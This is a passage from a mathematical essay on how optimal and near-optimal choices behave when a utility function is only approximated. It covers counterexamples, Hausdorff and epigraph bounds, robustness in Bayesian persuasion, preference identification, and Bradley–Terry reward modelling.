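If the error tends to zero at each option but not uniformly, the best choice under the approximation can still approach the worst option. Let u(x) = x on [0, 1], so the best option is x = 1. For n ≥ 2, let ûₙ equal u plus a triangular spike of height 2 that is centred at 1/n and reaches from 0 to 2/n. The spike adds nothing at x = 0, and it adds nothing at any x > 0 once n exceeds 2/x, so ûₙ(x) tends to u(x) at every option. But the best option under ûₙ is always the tip of the spike, x = 1/n. As n grows, this choice converges to x = 0, the worst option, and the regret rises towards 1.

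The 2δ bound does not help here because δ stays at 2. An analyst who tested ûₙ on any fixed, finite list of options would find no error once n was large enough. Requiring one number to bound the slopes of all the approximations would exclude this example, because convergence at every point of a compact interval would then be uniform. The sides of the spike have a slope of 2n, which grows without limit.

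**Compactness.** On the half-line [0, ∞), let

u(x) = 1 − x/(1 + x²).

Suppose the only best option under u is x = 0, with utility 1, and utility falls to 0.5 at x = 1 and then rises towards 1 without reaching it. Let ûₙ be u plus a narrow bump of height 1/n, centred at x = n² and extending at most half a unit on either side. The error is at most 1/n, so ûₙ converges uniformly to u. But ûₙ exceeds 1 at the top of the bump, because u(n²) is less than 1/n² below 1. For n = 10, an error of 0.1 moves the best choice from 0 to somewhere near 100, with a regret of only about 0.01. As n grows, the best choice under ûₙ moves off to infinity even though u has a unique best option, while the regret tends to zero.

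This could not happen with a function that has a finite maximum at 0 and does not approach that maximum in any other region. The closed-graph argument still works on the half-line, since any limit of best choices would be best under u, but these choices have no limit.

Even when every feasible set is compact, the best choices can fail to converge if no single compact region contains all the sets. Holá and Čapka give an example in which the nth feasible set is {0, n}. Restated as a maximisation problem, the example has a true utility of zero everywhere, and the nth approximation gives option 0 a score of −1/n and option n a score of 0. The error vanishes as n grows, but the best choice is always n. Under a weaker notion of convergence that ignores points escaping to infinity, the feasible sets converge to {0}, so the chosen option moves arbitrarily far from the only option in the limit set.

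If u is discontinuous, there may be no best choice to approximate. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reinforcement-learning agent, and allows utility functions other than a sum of rewards. In one example, the agent can wait or act at each step. Acting for the first time at step t yields 1 − 1/t, and never acting yields 0. Waiting one more step before acting always yields more, so no policy is optimal.

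The set of possible histories is compact here because the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, and two histories count as close if they agree for a long initial stretch. The histories in which the agent first acts at step 10, 100, 1,000 and so on therefore converge to the history in which it never acts. Their utilities tend to 1, but never acting has utility 0. Wyeth and Hutter restore an optimal policy by requiring a continuous utility function, which rules out this jump. Discounting has the same effect. For example, if each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the best time to act is step 4.

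An approximate utility can have a best choice even when the true one does not. For example, an agent that counts only the rewards of the first T steps waits until step T to act, and its true regret is 1/T. As T grows, this regret tends to zero, but the chosen policies converge to never acting, which has a regret of 1.

Jumps in u don't cause this trouble if u is upper semicontinuous, meaning that when options approach a limit, their utilities can't stay above the limit's utility by a fixed amount. On a fixed compact menu, such a u has a best option. Any best choice xₙ under ûₙ has true utility of at least max u − 2δₙ, so if these choices converge as δₙ goes to 0, their limit has utility max u.

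### When another party depends on the tie

The x/n example is harmless because the decision-maker is indifferent between the options that drop out of the best set and the one that remains, but someone else may care which is chosen. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, study this problem in Bayesian persuasion, where a sender decides in advance how to reveal information and a receiver then acts on it.

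In the leading example, a job candidate is qualified with probability one half and suggests referees, which influences what a recruiter learns. The recruiter can reject the candidate or offer a short-term or long-term contract. The candidate values rejection at 0, a short-term contract at 0.1 and a long-term contract at 1. The recruiter prefers to reject an unqualified candidate. If the candidate is qualified, a short-term contract is worth 0.84 to the recruiter, and a long-term contract is worth 0.84 plus or minus a tiny error.

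If the two contracts are worth exactly the same to the recruiter, the candidate should reveal everything. Half the time the recruiter learns that she is qualified, and if he breaks the tie in her favour, he offers a long-term contract, so her expected payoff is 0.5. If the long-term contract is worth even slightly less than 0.84, it is never the recruiter's best option, whatever he believes. The candidate can then do no better than to leave him either certain that she is unqualified or 75 per cent confident that she is qualified, which is just enough for him to offer a short-term contract. She gets that contract with probability two thirds, so her expected payoff is about 0.067.

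The recruiter's payoff hardly changes, but his set of best choices when he is certain has shrunk from two contracts to one, and the candidate's best attainable payoff has fallen by almost nine tenths. Although a small error in the receiver's utilities can sharply lower the sender's best payoff, Gradwohl and colleagues use part of Berge's theorem to show that a small enough error can't raise it by more than a small amount.

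When the candidate does not know the recruiter's exact utility, her choice depends on what she wants to avoid. If she maximises her worst-case payoff, she aims for 75 per cent confidence and secures 0.067, but she gives up more than 0.4 if the recruiter would have offered the long-term contract. Full revelation keeps the contract possible and lowers her payoff by only about 0.017 if he would not have offered it.

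For models with finitely many states and actions, Gradwohl and colleagues prove that four properties are equivalent. The first is that the sender's best payoff changes continuously with the receiver's utilities. The second and third are that a sender who doesn't know these utilities exactly can still get close to that payoff by maximising her worst-case payoff and by minimising her worst-case regret, respectively. The fourth is that her payoff doesn't depend on the receiver breaking ties in her favour. These properties hold if and only if she has an optimal policy that relies only on actions the receiver finds best over a full-dimensional region of beliefs, and her payoff doesn't depend on how he chooses between actions that are identical to him. The long-term contract doesn't meet the condition on beliefs because it is best only when the receiver is certain that the candidate is qualified.

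Such failures have measure zero among the receiver's possible utilities, a result that draws on earlier work by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin. Gradwohl and colleagues add two caveats. First, the error that a robust model can tolerate may be arbitrarily small, just as a unique best option may be only slightly better than the next best. Second, utilities in real institutions need not resemble random draws. For example, an official whose superiors punish wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals may approve an application only when certain that it should be approved.

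A compromise may also be optimal only when there is a tie. Suppose an official must give an indivisible good to one of two people and may flip a fair coin to decide. The expected utility of the coin flip is the average of the utilities of giving the good to each person, so flipping is among the best options only when the official is indifferent between them. If the sender cares about fairness and wants the coin flip, her plan depends on that indifference. An official who disliked coin-flipping even slightly would never choose it.

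## When near-optimal sets converge

The set of best options can lose members however small δ is, because options tied for first place have no margin. With a positive slack ε, the best options have a margin of ε, so a small enough error can't exclude them. Only options whose regret is exactly ε remain at risk. If each of these has better options arbitrarily close to it, the near-optimal set of û converges to that of u in Hausdorff distance, so location and completeness both hold in the limit.

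### A fixed slack

Let the menu be compact, let u be continuous and fix ε > 0. An option is a local maximum of u if no option within some distance of it has a higher utility. If no local maximum has a regret of exactly ε, the Hausdorff distance between N(ûₙ, ε) and N(u, ε) tends to zero as δₙ does.

N(ûₙ, ε) lies between N(u, ε − 2δₙ) and N(u, ε + 2δₙ) by the 2δ inclusions, so it converges to N(u, ε) if both of those sets do.

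As δₙ goes to zero, all members of the larger set get arbitrarily close to N(u, ε), by the same compactness argument as in the proof of Berge's theorem. Their regrets are at most ε + 2δₙ, so by continuity any limit of them has a regret of at most ε and belongs to N(u, ε). This half of the proof works for every ε, including zero.

For the smaller set, choose any r > 0 and cover N(u, ε) with finitely many balls of radius r/2 centred on its members. Each ball contains an option with regret below ε. If the centre's regret is below ε, the centre is such an option. Otherwise the centre's regret is exactly ε, so it is not a local maximum and the ball contains a better option. Pick one option with regret below ε from each ball. There are finitely many, so their regrets are all at most ε − m for some m > 0. Once 2δₙ ≤ m, they all belong to N(u, ε − 2δₙ), and every member of N(u, ε) is within r of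 one of them.

A function with two peaks shows what goes wrong at a bad slack. On [0, 4], let

u(x) = max(1 − |x − 1|, 0.6 − |x − 3|).

The main peak has height 1 at x = 1, and the second has height 0.6 at x = 3. With a slack of 0.4, the near-optimal set consists of the interval [0.6, 1.4] and the single point 3. If an approximation lowers the second peak by a millionth, 3 drops out. That point is 1.6 away from the nearest remaining option, so the Hausdorff distance between the original and approximate near-optimal sets is 1.6.

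This can happen at every bad slack. Suppose x has a regret of exactly ε and no option closer than r to x is better. Subtracting η(1 − d(x, z)/r) from the utility of every option z closer than r to x introduces an error of at most η. It leaves the maximum of u unchanged because every best option is at least r away from x. But x and all the options closer than r to it now have a regret above ε, so every option in the new near-optimal set is at least r away from x, however small η is. The condition on local maxima is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

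On a finite menu every option is a local maximum, because no other options are arbitrarily close to it. The bad slacks are then the positive regrets, which for the clinic are 0.2, 1, 4 and 8. A slack of 0.2 puts B exactly on the edge of the shortlist, so any survey that underestimates B relative to A removes B.

Only countably many slacks can be bad. A compact menu with a distance has a countable collection of balls such that every option lies in arbitrarily small balls from the collection. If x is a local maximum, one of these balls contains x and nothing better, so u(x) is the highest utility in that ball. Each ball has at most one highest utility, so the local maxima have only countably many different utilities. A plateau may contain uncountably many local maxima, but they all have the same utility.

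An analyst who draws the slack ε at random from an interval therefore has no chance of hitting a bad value. But with a fixed error, a slack close to a bad value can be just as harmful. In the two-peak example, a slack of 0.5 gives the intervals [0.5, 1.5] and [2.9, 3.1]. An error of 0.04 changes this set by a Hausdorff distance of at most 0.08. An error of 0.06 can raise the main peak and lower the second until their heights differ by 0.52. The second interval then disappears, and the Hausdorff distance jumps to 1.6.

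Bad slacks can also be close together. The path of a Brownian motion, a standard model of a randomly fluctuating quantity, almost surely has a local maximum in every time interval. The heights of these maxima are dense in the path's range, so every slack within that range has bad ones arbitrarily close to it. The near-optimal sets still converge for almost every ε, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

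### Concave utility

If u is concave, it has no local maximum below its peak, so no positive slack is bad. Concavity also gives a rate of convergence. Suppose the menu is a convex set of diameter D (the greatest distance between two options), distances come from a norm, and u has a maximiser. If 2δ ≤ ε, the Hausdorff distance between N(û, ε) and N(u, ε) is at most 2δD/ε.

To prove this, move an option x a fraction t of the way towards x*. The new option is (1 − t)x + t·x*, which is at most tD away from x. By concavity, its regret is at most (1 − t) times the regret of x.

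- If x is in N(u, ε), take t = 2δ/ε. The new regret is at most ε − 2δ, so the new option is in N(û, ε) by the left-hand inclusion.
- If x is in N(û, ε), its regret under u is at most ε + 2δ by the right-hand inclusion. Take t = 2δ/(ε + 2δ). The new regret is at most ε, so the new option is in N(u, ε).

The first move covers a distance of at most 2δD/ε and the second at most 2δD/(ε + 2δ), which is smaller.

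For D = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2. A risk-averse investor's expected utility is concave in the portfolio shares. If distance is the share of money that must be moved, the set of portfolios without borrowing or short selling has a diameter of 1. So from any portfolio within 0.1 of the best under u, the investor can reach one within 0.1 of the best under û by moving at most 20 per cent of the money. The same holds with u and û swapped.

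The bound can't be improved. Let u(x) = −0.1x on [0, 1], so a slack of 0.1 admits the whole interval. Let û overstate u by 0.01 at x = 0, and let the error fall steadily to −0.01 at x = 0.8 and stay there up to x = 1. The highest value of û is then 0.01, and its value at x = 0.8 is −0.09, so the same slack admits only [0, 0.8] under û. The option x = 1 is 0.2 away from the nearest option in that set.

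The proof doesn't require û to be concave, which is useful because a fitted approximation may have small wiggles. If û is concave and has a maximiser, we can move options towards that maximiser instead, and both excesses are at most 2δD/(ε + 2δ). This bound is 0.167 in the numerical example and needs no restriction on δ.

The bound is the error times a fixed factor, 2D/ε, so the near-optimal set is Lipschitz continuous in the utility function. Attouch and Wets (1987), in *Lipschitzian Stability of Epsilon-Approximate Solutions in Convex Optimization*, proved a Lipschitz result of this kind for the epigraph distance, a more permissive measure of error that also treats small sideways shifts of the function as small. The journal version, the third part of *Quantitative stability of variational systems* (1993), adds a similar result for sets of options that meet a fixed standard.

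Rockafellar and Wets give explicit constants in their book *Variational Analysis*. Chan and Mar (2015), in *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization*, restate their theorem. Converted to maximisation, it covers two concave, upper semicontinuous functions on ordinary n-dimensional space, each with a best option inside a ball of radius r around the origin and a maximum below r. If η is the epigraph distance between the functions, then inside the ball neither near-optimal set extends beyond the other by more than

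η + 4rη/(ε + 2η).

A ball of radius r has diameter 2r, so the second term is the bound 2δD/(ε + 2δ) for two concave functions, with D = 2r and η in place of δ. The additional η allows for sideways shifts.

As the slack ε shrinks, the multiple 2D/ε grows without limit. For D = 1, it is 20 at a slack of 0.1 and 2,000 at a slack of 0.001. To keep the sets within a distance r of each other, the analyst needs a slack of at least 2δD/r. A larger slack makes the set more stable but also admits worse options.

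Chan and Mar apply the theorem to robust linear optimisation, where a plan must satisfy its constraints for every possible value of some uncertain coefficients. An error in the set of possible values, called the uncertainty set, changes which plans are feasible. For a linear objective with coefficient vector c, they show that the distance between the near-optimal sets is at most (1 + 4r/ε)(1 + ‖c‖) times the distance between the feasible sets. With r = 1, ε = 0.1 and ‖c‖ = 1, the multiplier is 82, so if the feasible sets differ by 0.001, the near-optimal sets differ by at most 0.082.

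They also bound the change in the feasible set, provided that some plan satisfies every constraint by a margin. This bound grows without limit as the constraints come closer to contradicting one another. They prove that the set of exactly optimal plans is upper hemicontinuous but give no rate. A positive slack thus gives Lipschitz continuity even when the feasible set changes, as long as it stays convex. The result doesn't cover Royset's cubic constraint because its feasible set, an isolated point plus a half-line, isn't convex.

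### Shrinking the slack

With a fixed slack ε, the near-optimal set can include options whose regret is as large as ε, even when the error δ is tiny. Recovering the best set itself requires a slack that shrinks with the error but stays large enough to allow for it. For any continuous u on a compact menu, if εₙ ≥ 2δₙ and εₙ tends to zero, then N(ûₙ, εₙ) converges to the best set B(u) in Hausdorff distance.

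The left-hand inclusion gives

B(u) ⊆ N(u, εₙ − 2δₙ) ⊆ N(ûₙ, εₙ),

so the approximate set contains every best option at every stage, not just in the limit. The right-hand inclusion puts the approximate set inside N(u, εₙ + 2δₙ), whose total slack tends to zero. By the compactness argument used for a fixed slack, the excess of this set over B(u) also tends to zero. The proof needs no condition on local maxima, and u may have any number of ties.

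In the x/n example, where u is zero on [0, 1], the uniform error is 1/n and a slack of 2/n admits the whole interval. A slack of 1/n is also enough, because the error only varies between 0 and 1/n. A slack of 1/(2n) gives the set [0.5, 1] for every n, which omits half of the best options. A slack of 1/n² gives [1 − 1/n, 1], which shrinks to the single option 1. All four slacks tend to zero, but only the first two are at least as large as the variation in the error, and only those two recover the best set.

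Royset gives a more general version in his tutorial. If the functions converge in the epigraph sense and their optimal values also converge, the near-optimal sets converge to the best set for some sequence of slacks that tends to zero. The theorem doesn't specify the sequence, but if a bound on δₙ is known, twice that bound works. Without a bound, the analyst can't tell from ûₙ alone whether the slack is large enough, because the same function could be an approximation that has lost half of the best options or an exact utility function under which those options were never best.

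Statisticians face this problem when several parameter values fit the data equally well. For example, if a survey records income only in brackets, the average income could lie anywhere between the average of the lower ends and the average of the upper ends. Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer (2007), in *Estimation and Confidence Regions for Parameter Sets in Econometric Models*, study such problems using a criterion that measures how badly each parameter value fits. With unlimited data, every value in the true set would fit perfectly. In a finite sample, random variation can leave only one value with the best fit.

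Their remedy is to keep every value whose criterion is within a small slack of the best. In standard cases, the sampling error of the criterion on the true set is of order 1/n for a sample of size n, so a slack of (log n)/n eventually exceeds the error while still tending to zero. This slack is 0.0069 for a thousand observations and 0.000014 for a million. Because the error is random, the estimated set contains the true one only with a probability that tends to 1. The rate also doesn't determine what constant to multiply the slack by. A slack of 10(log n)/n works equally well in the limit but can give a much larger set in an actual sample.

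### How fast choices approach the best set

For a given error, the shape of the peak determines how far the choice can move. Suppose the regret of every option is at least c times its squared distance from the best set, for some c > 0. A maximiser of û has a regret of at most 2δ, so its distance d from the best set satisfies c·d² ≤ 2δ, and therefore

d ≤ √(2δ/c).

For u(x) = 2x − x², the regret is (x − 1)², so c = 1. An error of 0.005 can move the choice by at most 0.1. Keeping the move within 0.01 would require an error of 0.00005, a hundred times smaller. If the decision-maker accepts any option in N(û, ε), the bound becomes √((ε + 2δ)/c). A slack of ε = 2δ ensures that this set includes every best option, and the bound is then 2√(δ/c), or about 0.14 for an error of 0.005.

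Flatter peaks give weaker bounds. If the regret is at least dᵖ, where d is again the distance from the best set, the bound is (2δ) raised to the power 1/p:

| Regret at distance d | Bound for δ = 0.005 | Bound for δ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| d² | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| d⁴ | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| d⁸ | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Making the approximation 100 times more accurate reduces the bound by a factor of 100 for the sharp peak in the first row, but by a factor of less than 2 for the flat peak in the last row. The regret is at most 0.01 in every row of the middle column, so a flat peak makes the optimum harder to locate without making the choice worse.

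In *Quantitative Stability of Variational Systems*, Attouch and Wets (1988) treat peaks of any shape. They describe a peak with a function φ, where the regret at distance t from the best option is at least φ(t), and φ(t) can approach zero only if t does. Citing Zolezzi, they note that such a φ exists exactly when the problem is well posed, meaning that the best option is unique and any sequence of options whose utilities approach the maximum converges to it. The largest possible φ gives the best bounds. If φ is proportional to t, the best option is Lipschitz stable. If φ is proportional to t², the bound involves a root of the error, as above, and Attouch and Wets show that this type of bound is the best possible.

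These results concern local optima, so φ only has to describe the regret within some radius of the peak. This isn't enough to locate the overall best choice under û. Utility could fall steeply around the clinic's site A, and site B, 80 km away, could still score higher in the survey. The square-root bound applies to the overall choice only if regret grows as required across the whole menu.

Concavity makes this easier to check. Attouch and Wets prove that for a concave u (in their version, a convex function to minimise), the largest φ has a ratio φ(t)/t that never falls as t grows. So if the regret at distance t from the peak is at least c·t² for t up to ρ, it is at least cρ·t beyond ρ, and any error with 2δ < cρ² keeps the choice within ρ of the peak. For a smooth u of one variable, any c below half the absolute value of the second derivative at the peak works near the peak. For 2x − x²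 the second derivative is −2, so any c below 1 works, and in this case c = 1 does too.

The bound contains a square root because it allows for the worst possible error, which lowers the peak and raises a nearby point. Let u(x) = −x² on [−1, 1]. An error that rises from −0.005 at x = 0 to 0.005 at x = 0.1 makes these two options tie, so the choice can move by 0.1. An error of the same size that tilts the function, û(x) = −x² + 0.005x, moves the best choice by only 0.0025.

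More generally, suppose the error changes by at most λ per unit of distance. It can then raise the chosen option's value relative to the nearest best option's by at most λd. The regret is no larger than this, so c·d² ≤ λd and d ≤ λ/c. The bound on d is now proportional to λ rather than to the square root of δ. Attouch and Wets derive half this bound, λ/(2c), for a pure tilt of a function that is strongly concave with constant c, meaning that the function stays concave when c times the squared distance from the origin is added to it. Their bound is exact for the tilted parabola. An analyst who cares about the location of the choice should therefore check the slopes of û as well as its values.

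### Functions that shift sideways

The uniform error between two utility functions can be large even when they look almost the same. Suppose a lorry may carry up to 40 tonnes, its load is worth one unit per tonne, and the police confiscate the whole load if the lorry is overweight. Then u(x) = x for x ≤ 40 and u(x) = 0 for larger loads. An operator who believes the limit is 40.1 tonnes uses a function û that is the same except that it drops to 0 above 40.1. At a load of 40.1 tonnes, û is 40.1 and u is 0, so δ is 40.1 and the 2δ bound is useless, even though the best loads under the two functions differ by only 0.1 tonnes.

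The epigraph distance compares the shapes of the functions instead. In minimisation, the epigraph of a function is the region on or above its graph. For maximisation, we use the region on or below the graph. The distance between two points in these regions is the larger of the distance between their options and the difference between their heights. The epigraph distance η is the Hausdorff distance between the two regions, except that each excess covers only points within a radius ρ of a chosen centre.

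The Kenmochi condition is an equivalent description that doesn't mention regions. Leaving the radius aside, η is the smallest number such that, for every option x, some option within η of x has a true utility of at least û(x) − η, and the same holds with u and û exchanged. (If there is no smallest number, η is the greatest lower bound.) For the lorry, η is 0.1. The misjudged option, 40.1 tonnes, has a score of 40.1, and the option of 40 tonnes, only 0.1 away, has a true utility of 40. If u and û differ by at most δ everywhere, η is at most δ, because x itself can serve as the nearby option.

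Royset proves two bounds, which become the following for maximisation:

- The maxima of u and û differ by at most η.
- For any slack ε′ > ε + 2η, every member of N(û, ε) within the radius ρ lies within η of a member of N(u, ε′).

The second proof resembles the proof of the 2δ inclusions. Take an option x in N(û, ε) and any small γ > 0. By the definition of η, some option y within η + γ of x has u(y) ≥ û(x) − η − γ. Since û(x) ≥ max û − ε and max û ≥ max u − η, the regret of y under u is at most ε + 2η + γ.

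The γ is necessary because there may be no nearest point. Royset's counterexample is the pair of functions from the first section, both equal to −x, where u excludes x = 0 and û includes it. Here η = 0, so if ε = 0, then ε + 2η is also 0. With a slack of exactly 0, the set for u is empty and the excess is infinite. With any ε′ > 0, the excess is 0. If the options are points in n-dimensional space and the region below the graph of u is closed, a nearest point exists and a slack of exactly ε + 2η is enough.

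The radius ρ must also be large enough that both maxima are greater than ε − ρ and at most ρ, and that both functions have options arbitrarily close to their maxima within ρ of the centre. Suppose u is zero everywhere on the number line and û(x) is the smaller of 1 and x/1,000. Within a radius of 10 around the origin, the functions never differ by more than 0.01, so η is at most 0.01. But the maximum of u is 0 and the maximum of û is 1, because û doesn't reach its maximum until x = 1,000, which is outside the radius.

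Royset's second bound guarantees less than the 2δ inclusions. It ensures only that the chosen option is near a good one, not that it is good itself. The operator who loads 40.1 tonnes is only 0.1 tonnes away from the best load but loses the entire cargo. The weaker guarantee is acceptable if someone can adjust the choice afterwards, for instance by weighing the lorry and unloading a little, but not if the choice is final.

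The epigraph distance also depends on how we weigh distances between options against differences in utility. If we measure the load in kilograms but leave the utility units alone, the two limits are 100 units apart. It is then shorter to go straight down from the misjudged option's score to its true utility of 0, and η rises from 0.1 to 40.1. Royset's bounds hold for any choice of distance, so analysts may rescale it, but the bounds are only informative if a distance of η between options and a utility difference of η are both small for their purpose.

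A fixed standard needs a smaller allowance than one measured from the maximum. Suppose the decision-maker accepts every option with û(x) ≥ a. Royset shows that if a lies between −ρ and ρ, then for any standard b < a − η, each accepted option within the radius lies within η of an option with u at least b. The allowance is η rather than 2η because the standard doesn't move when the maximum does. With a uniform error, every accepted option has a true utility of at least a − δ. If the health authority accepts sites that score 9.5 or more, their true utilities are at least 9.2.

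The epigraph view also suggests a fix for the cubic constraint, where an error of 0.01 moved the answer from 1 to just below −1. Royset recommends replacing the hard constraint with a penalty. Let α be a bound on the errors in the objective and the constraints, and let θ be the penalty per unit of violation. If the true objective is continuous and the true constraint functions are lower semicontinuous, the penalised problems converge to the original in the epigraph sense as θ grows without limit and θα tends to zero. The second condition is needed because the penalty multiplies errors in the constraints by θ.

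For the cubic, α is 0.01. With θ = 10, the approximate problem is to maximise

x − 10·max(0, x³ − x² − x + 1.01).

The penalized problem's best choice is x ≈ 1.025, with a value of about 0.91, while the original problem's is x = 1, with a value of 1. The penalty keeps the choice near 1, but at x = 1.025 the left-hand side of the true constraint is about 0.0012 and must be at most zero, so the choice is still forbidden if the constraint is absolute.

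## Utilities estimated from observed choices

The convergence results so far assume that the uniform error δ shrinks to zero. It may not when an analyst estimates û from people's choices. A choice between two options only shows which one the person prefers, and many utility functions fit any finite list of choices. Whether more data improves û depends on what the analyst can assume about people's preferences and their mistakes.

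### Comparing preferences without numbers

Choices reveal a ranking, so we first need a measure of closeness between rankings. We can write a preference as the set of all ordered pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y. Two preferences are then two sets of pairs, and on a compact menu we can take the Hausdorff distance between them. Economists call convergence in this distance closed convergence. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Preference Identification*, give a definition that also covers menus that are not compact. A sequence of preferences converges to a limit if two conditions hold for every pair (x, y):

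- If x is at least as good as y in the limit, then for any r > 0, every preference from some point on contains a pair within r of (x, y).
- If, for every r > 0, infinitely many of the preferences contain a pair within r of (x, y), then x is at least as good as y in the limit.

The second condition replaces the closed-graph step in the proof of Berge's theorem. If xₙ is best under the nth preference and these options converge to x, then for any other option y the pairs (xₙ, y) converge to (x, y), so x is at least as good as y under the limiting preference. On a compact menu, the best choices therefore end up close to the set of best choices under the limiting preference.

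### Fitting every answer without learning the preference

Chambers and colleagues consider an experimenter who repeatedly offers a person two options and records the choice. The person has a continuous preference and never makes a mistake. The experimenter eventually offers options arbitrarily close to every option on the menu, and eventually pairs each offered option with every other. If the menu has no gaps, only one continuous preference fits the infinite list of answers.

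Finite lists are much less informative. Suppose the menu is [0, 1], the person prefers larger numbers, and the experimenter asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If the smallest number asked about so far is 0.01, let û(x) = x from 0.01 upwards, and let û rise steadily to 2 as x falls from 0.01 to 0. This function is continuous and fits every answer, but its maximum is at 0, the person's least preferred option. The same construction works after any finite number of questions, with a steeper rise if the smallest number asked about is closer to 0.

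Chambers and colleagues prove that the fitted preferences can even converge to indifference between all options, whatever the true preference is. They divide the menu into tiny cells, each containing at most one option from the experiment. Within each cell, û takes the correct value, between 0 and 1, at that option, but reaches 2 at one point and −2 at another before returning to 0 at the border. Any option x is therefore close to one where û is 2, and any option y is close to one where û is −2, so in the limit every x is at least as good as every y. Every cell contains an option that maximises û, including the cell around the worst option, so the regret of someone who maximises û need not shrink at all.

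### What monotonicity adds

These examples fail if the analyst knows in advance that some options are better than others. Suppose the options are bundles of goods, and that the true preference and every fitted one are continuous and rank a bundle higher if it contains more of every good. Chambers and colleagues prove that any sequence of such fitted preferences converges to the true preference as the list of answers they fit grows.

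Because preferences are monotone, one answer can settle many comparisons. If someone prefers 3 apples and 3 pears to 5 apples and 1 pear, any fitted preference must also rank 4 apples and 4 pears above 4.5 apples and half a pear. When x is strictly better than y, the experimenter eventually asks for a comparison between a bundle slightly smaller than x and one slightly larger than y, and the answer also determines the order of x and y.

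The theorem allows for indifference. A person who must name one option may pick x even if y is just as good, so the analyst infers only that x is at least as good as y. If the experiment can also detect ties, a weaker monotonicity assumption is enough, and the result extends to gambles over money. In both versions, every fitted preference converges, even if it comes from the wrong family. For example, if an analyst fits a model with distorted probabilities to the choices of someone who maximises expected utility, the error disappears in the limit.

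Some menus, such as sets of texts, have no order that everyone accepts. Chambers and colleagues mention lotteries over school places, where monotonicity would require all families to rank the schools identically. The analyst can instead restrict û to a compact set of continuous functions, which excludes the ever-steeper ones above. Convergence then doesn't require monotonicity if every preference in the set is locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, some pair arbitrarily close to (x, y) has a strict preference in the same direction. Expected utility over finitely many prizes meets these conditions once the analyst excludes total indifference and fixes the additive constant and the scale.

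### From preferences to utilities

Fitted utilities can converge to a constant function even when each one represents the true preference exactly. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example like the following. Let the true utility be u(x) = x on [0, 1] and the fitted utilities be ûₖ(x) = 1 + x/k. Every ûₖ ranks the options correctly, but as k grows these functions converge to the constant 1, under which all options tie. Maximising ûₖ still selects x = 1 for every k, but once k reaches 10, every option in [0, 1] is within 0.1 of the maximum and so counts as near-optimal at that tolerance.

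Fixing the ends of the scale solves this problem. For gambles over money whose payments may also depend on an unknown state of the world, Chambers and colleagues give the lowest payment a utility of 0 and the highest a utility of 1. The utility of any other payment is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between receiving that payment for sure and a gamble that pays the highest amount with probability p and the lowest otherwise. If the preferences converge, these indifferences carry over to the limit, so the normalised utilities converge too. The convergence is uniform because the menu is compact, so δ tends to zero and the earlier results on value, location and completeness apply.

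The same paper allows for mistakes. The experimenter draws pairs of bundles at random, and the person picks the better bundle in each pair with probability at least Θ, where Θ > 1/2. The analyst chooses the utility function that agrees with the most choices. If the person is right about a pair with probability q, a function that misorders the pair agrees with the choice with probability 1 − q instead of q. Each misordered pair therefore lowers the expected agreement by at least 2Θ − 1, so with enough data the true preference can be distinguished from others.

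In this setting, a bundle's utility is the number t for which the person is indifferent between the bundle and t units of every good. Suppose that one number bounds the slopes of all candidate utilities, and that there is a limit to how many comparisons the family of candidates can fit for every possible set of answers. Then the bound on the uniform error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)) for n comparisons and d goods. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for two goods and about a million times as many for ten.

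### The Bradley–Terry model

The requirement that Θ exceed one half is strong, because people are close to guessing when two options are almost equally good. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response y₁ beats y₂ for prompt x is 1/(1 + e^(−[u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂)])), which tends to one half as the two utilities approach each other, so the theorem above doesn't apply. However, the model lets the analyst use how often a response wins as well as which one wins more often. If p is the probability that y₁ wins, then u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂) = log(p/(1 − p)).

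Suppose annotators prefer A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons and B to C in 88 of 100. The estimated utility differences are log(73/27) = 0.99 and log(88/12) = 1.99. If we set C to 0, B scores 1.99 and A scores 2.99, and the model predicts that A beats C about 95 per cent of the time. The estimates are less reliable when one option almost always wins. Raising the win rate from 50 to 51 per cent changes the estimated difference by 0.04, but raising it from 99 to 99.5 per cent changes it by 0.7. If A never lost to B, the estimated difference between them would be infinite.

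Such frequencies are rarely available for reward models. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots using 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each chatbot on average. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the model must predict scores from features of the text, usually a list of numbers computed by a neural network. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

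Sun and colleagues prove that the probabilities predicted by neural networks converge under smoothness assumptions. Their bound is an average over comparisons like those in the data. An error in probability produces an error in score about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large, which is a factor of 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.99. They conclude that annotators should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

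### What comparisons leave undetermined

Bradley–Terry comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. This doesn't affect choices between responses to the same prompt, but it prevents comparisons of utility across prompts, such as deciding which of two conversations went worse. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in restricting annotators to one prompt at a time. Having annotators compare responses to different prompts would determine the constants, provided that they can sensibly compare, say, a poem with tax advice.

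The scale is also undetermined if the annotators' noise level, s, is unknown. To account for this noise, the difference u(x, y₁) − u(x, y₂) in the formula is divided by s. A winning rate of 73 per cent then corresponds to a difference of 1 if s = 1 and 2 if s = 2. If the better response also carries a penalty of 1.5, it is worth choosing only if s = 2.

A single unknown scale s is easy to offset by adjusting the penalty, but this is harder if s varies between prompts or between kinds of difference. Suppose 98 per cent of annotators notice and prefer correct punctuation, but only 60 per cent recognise and prefer the correct dose of a drug. The fitted differences are 3.9 for punctuation and 0.4 for the dose, although the dose matters far more. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course that annotators often record how much better one response is, for instance on an eight-point scale, but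 that almost everyone reduces these judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This discards information that could help set s.

### Whether order is enough

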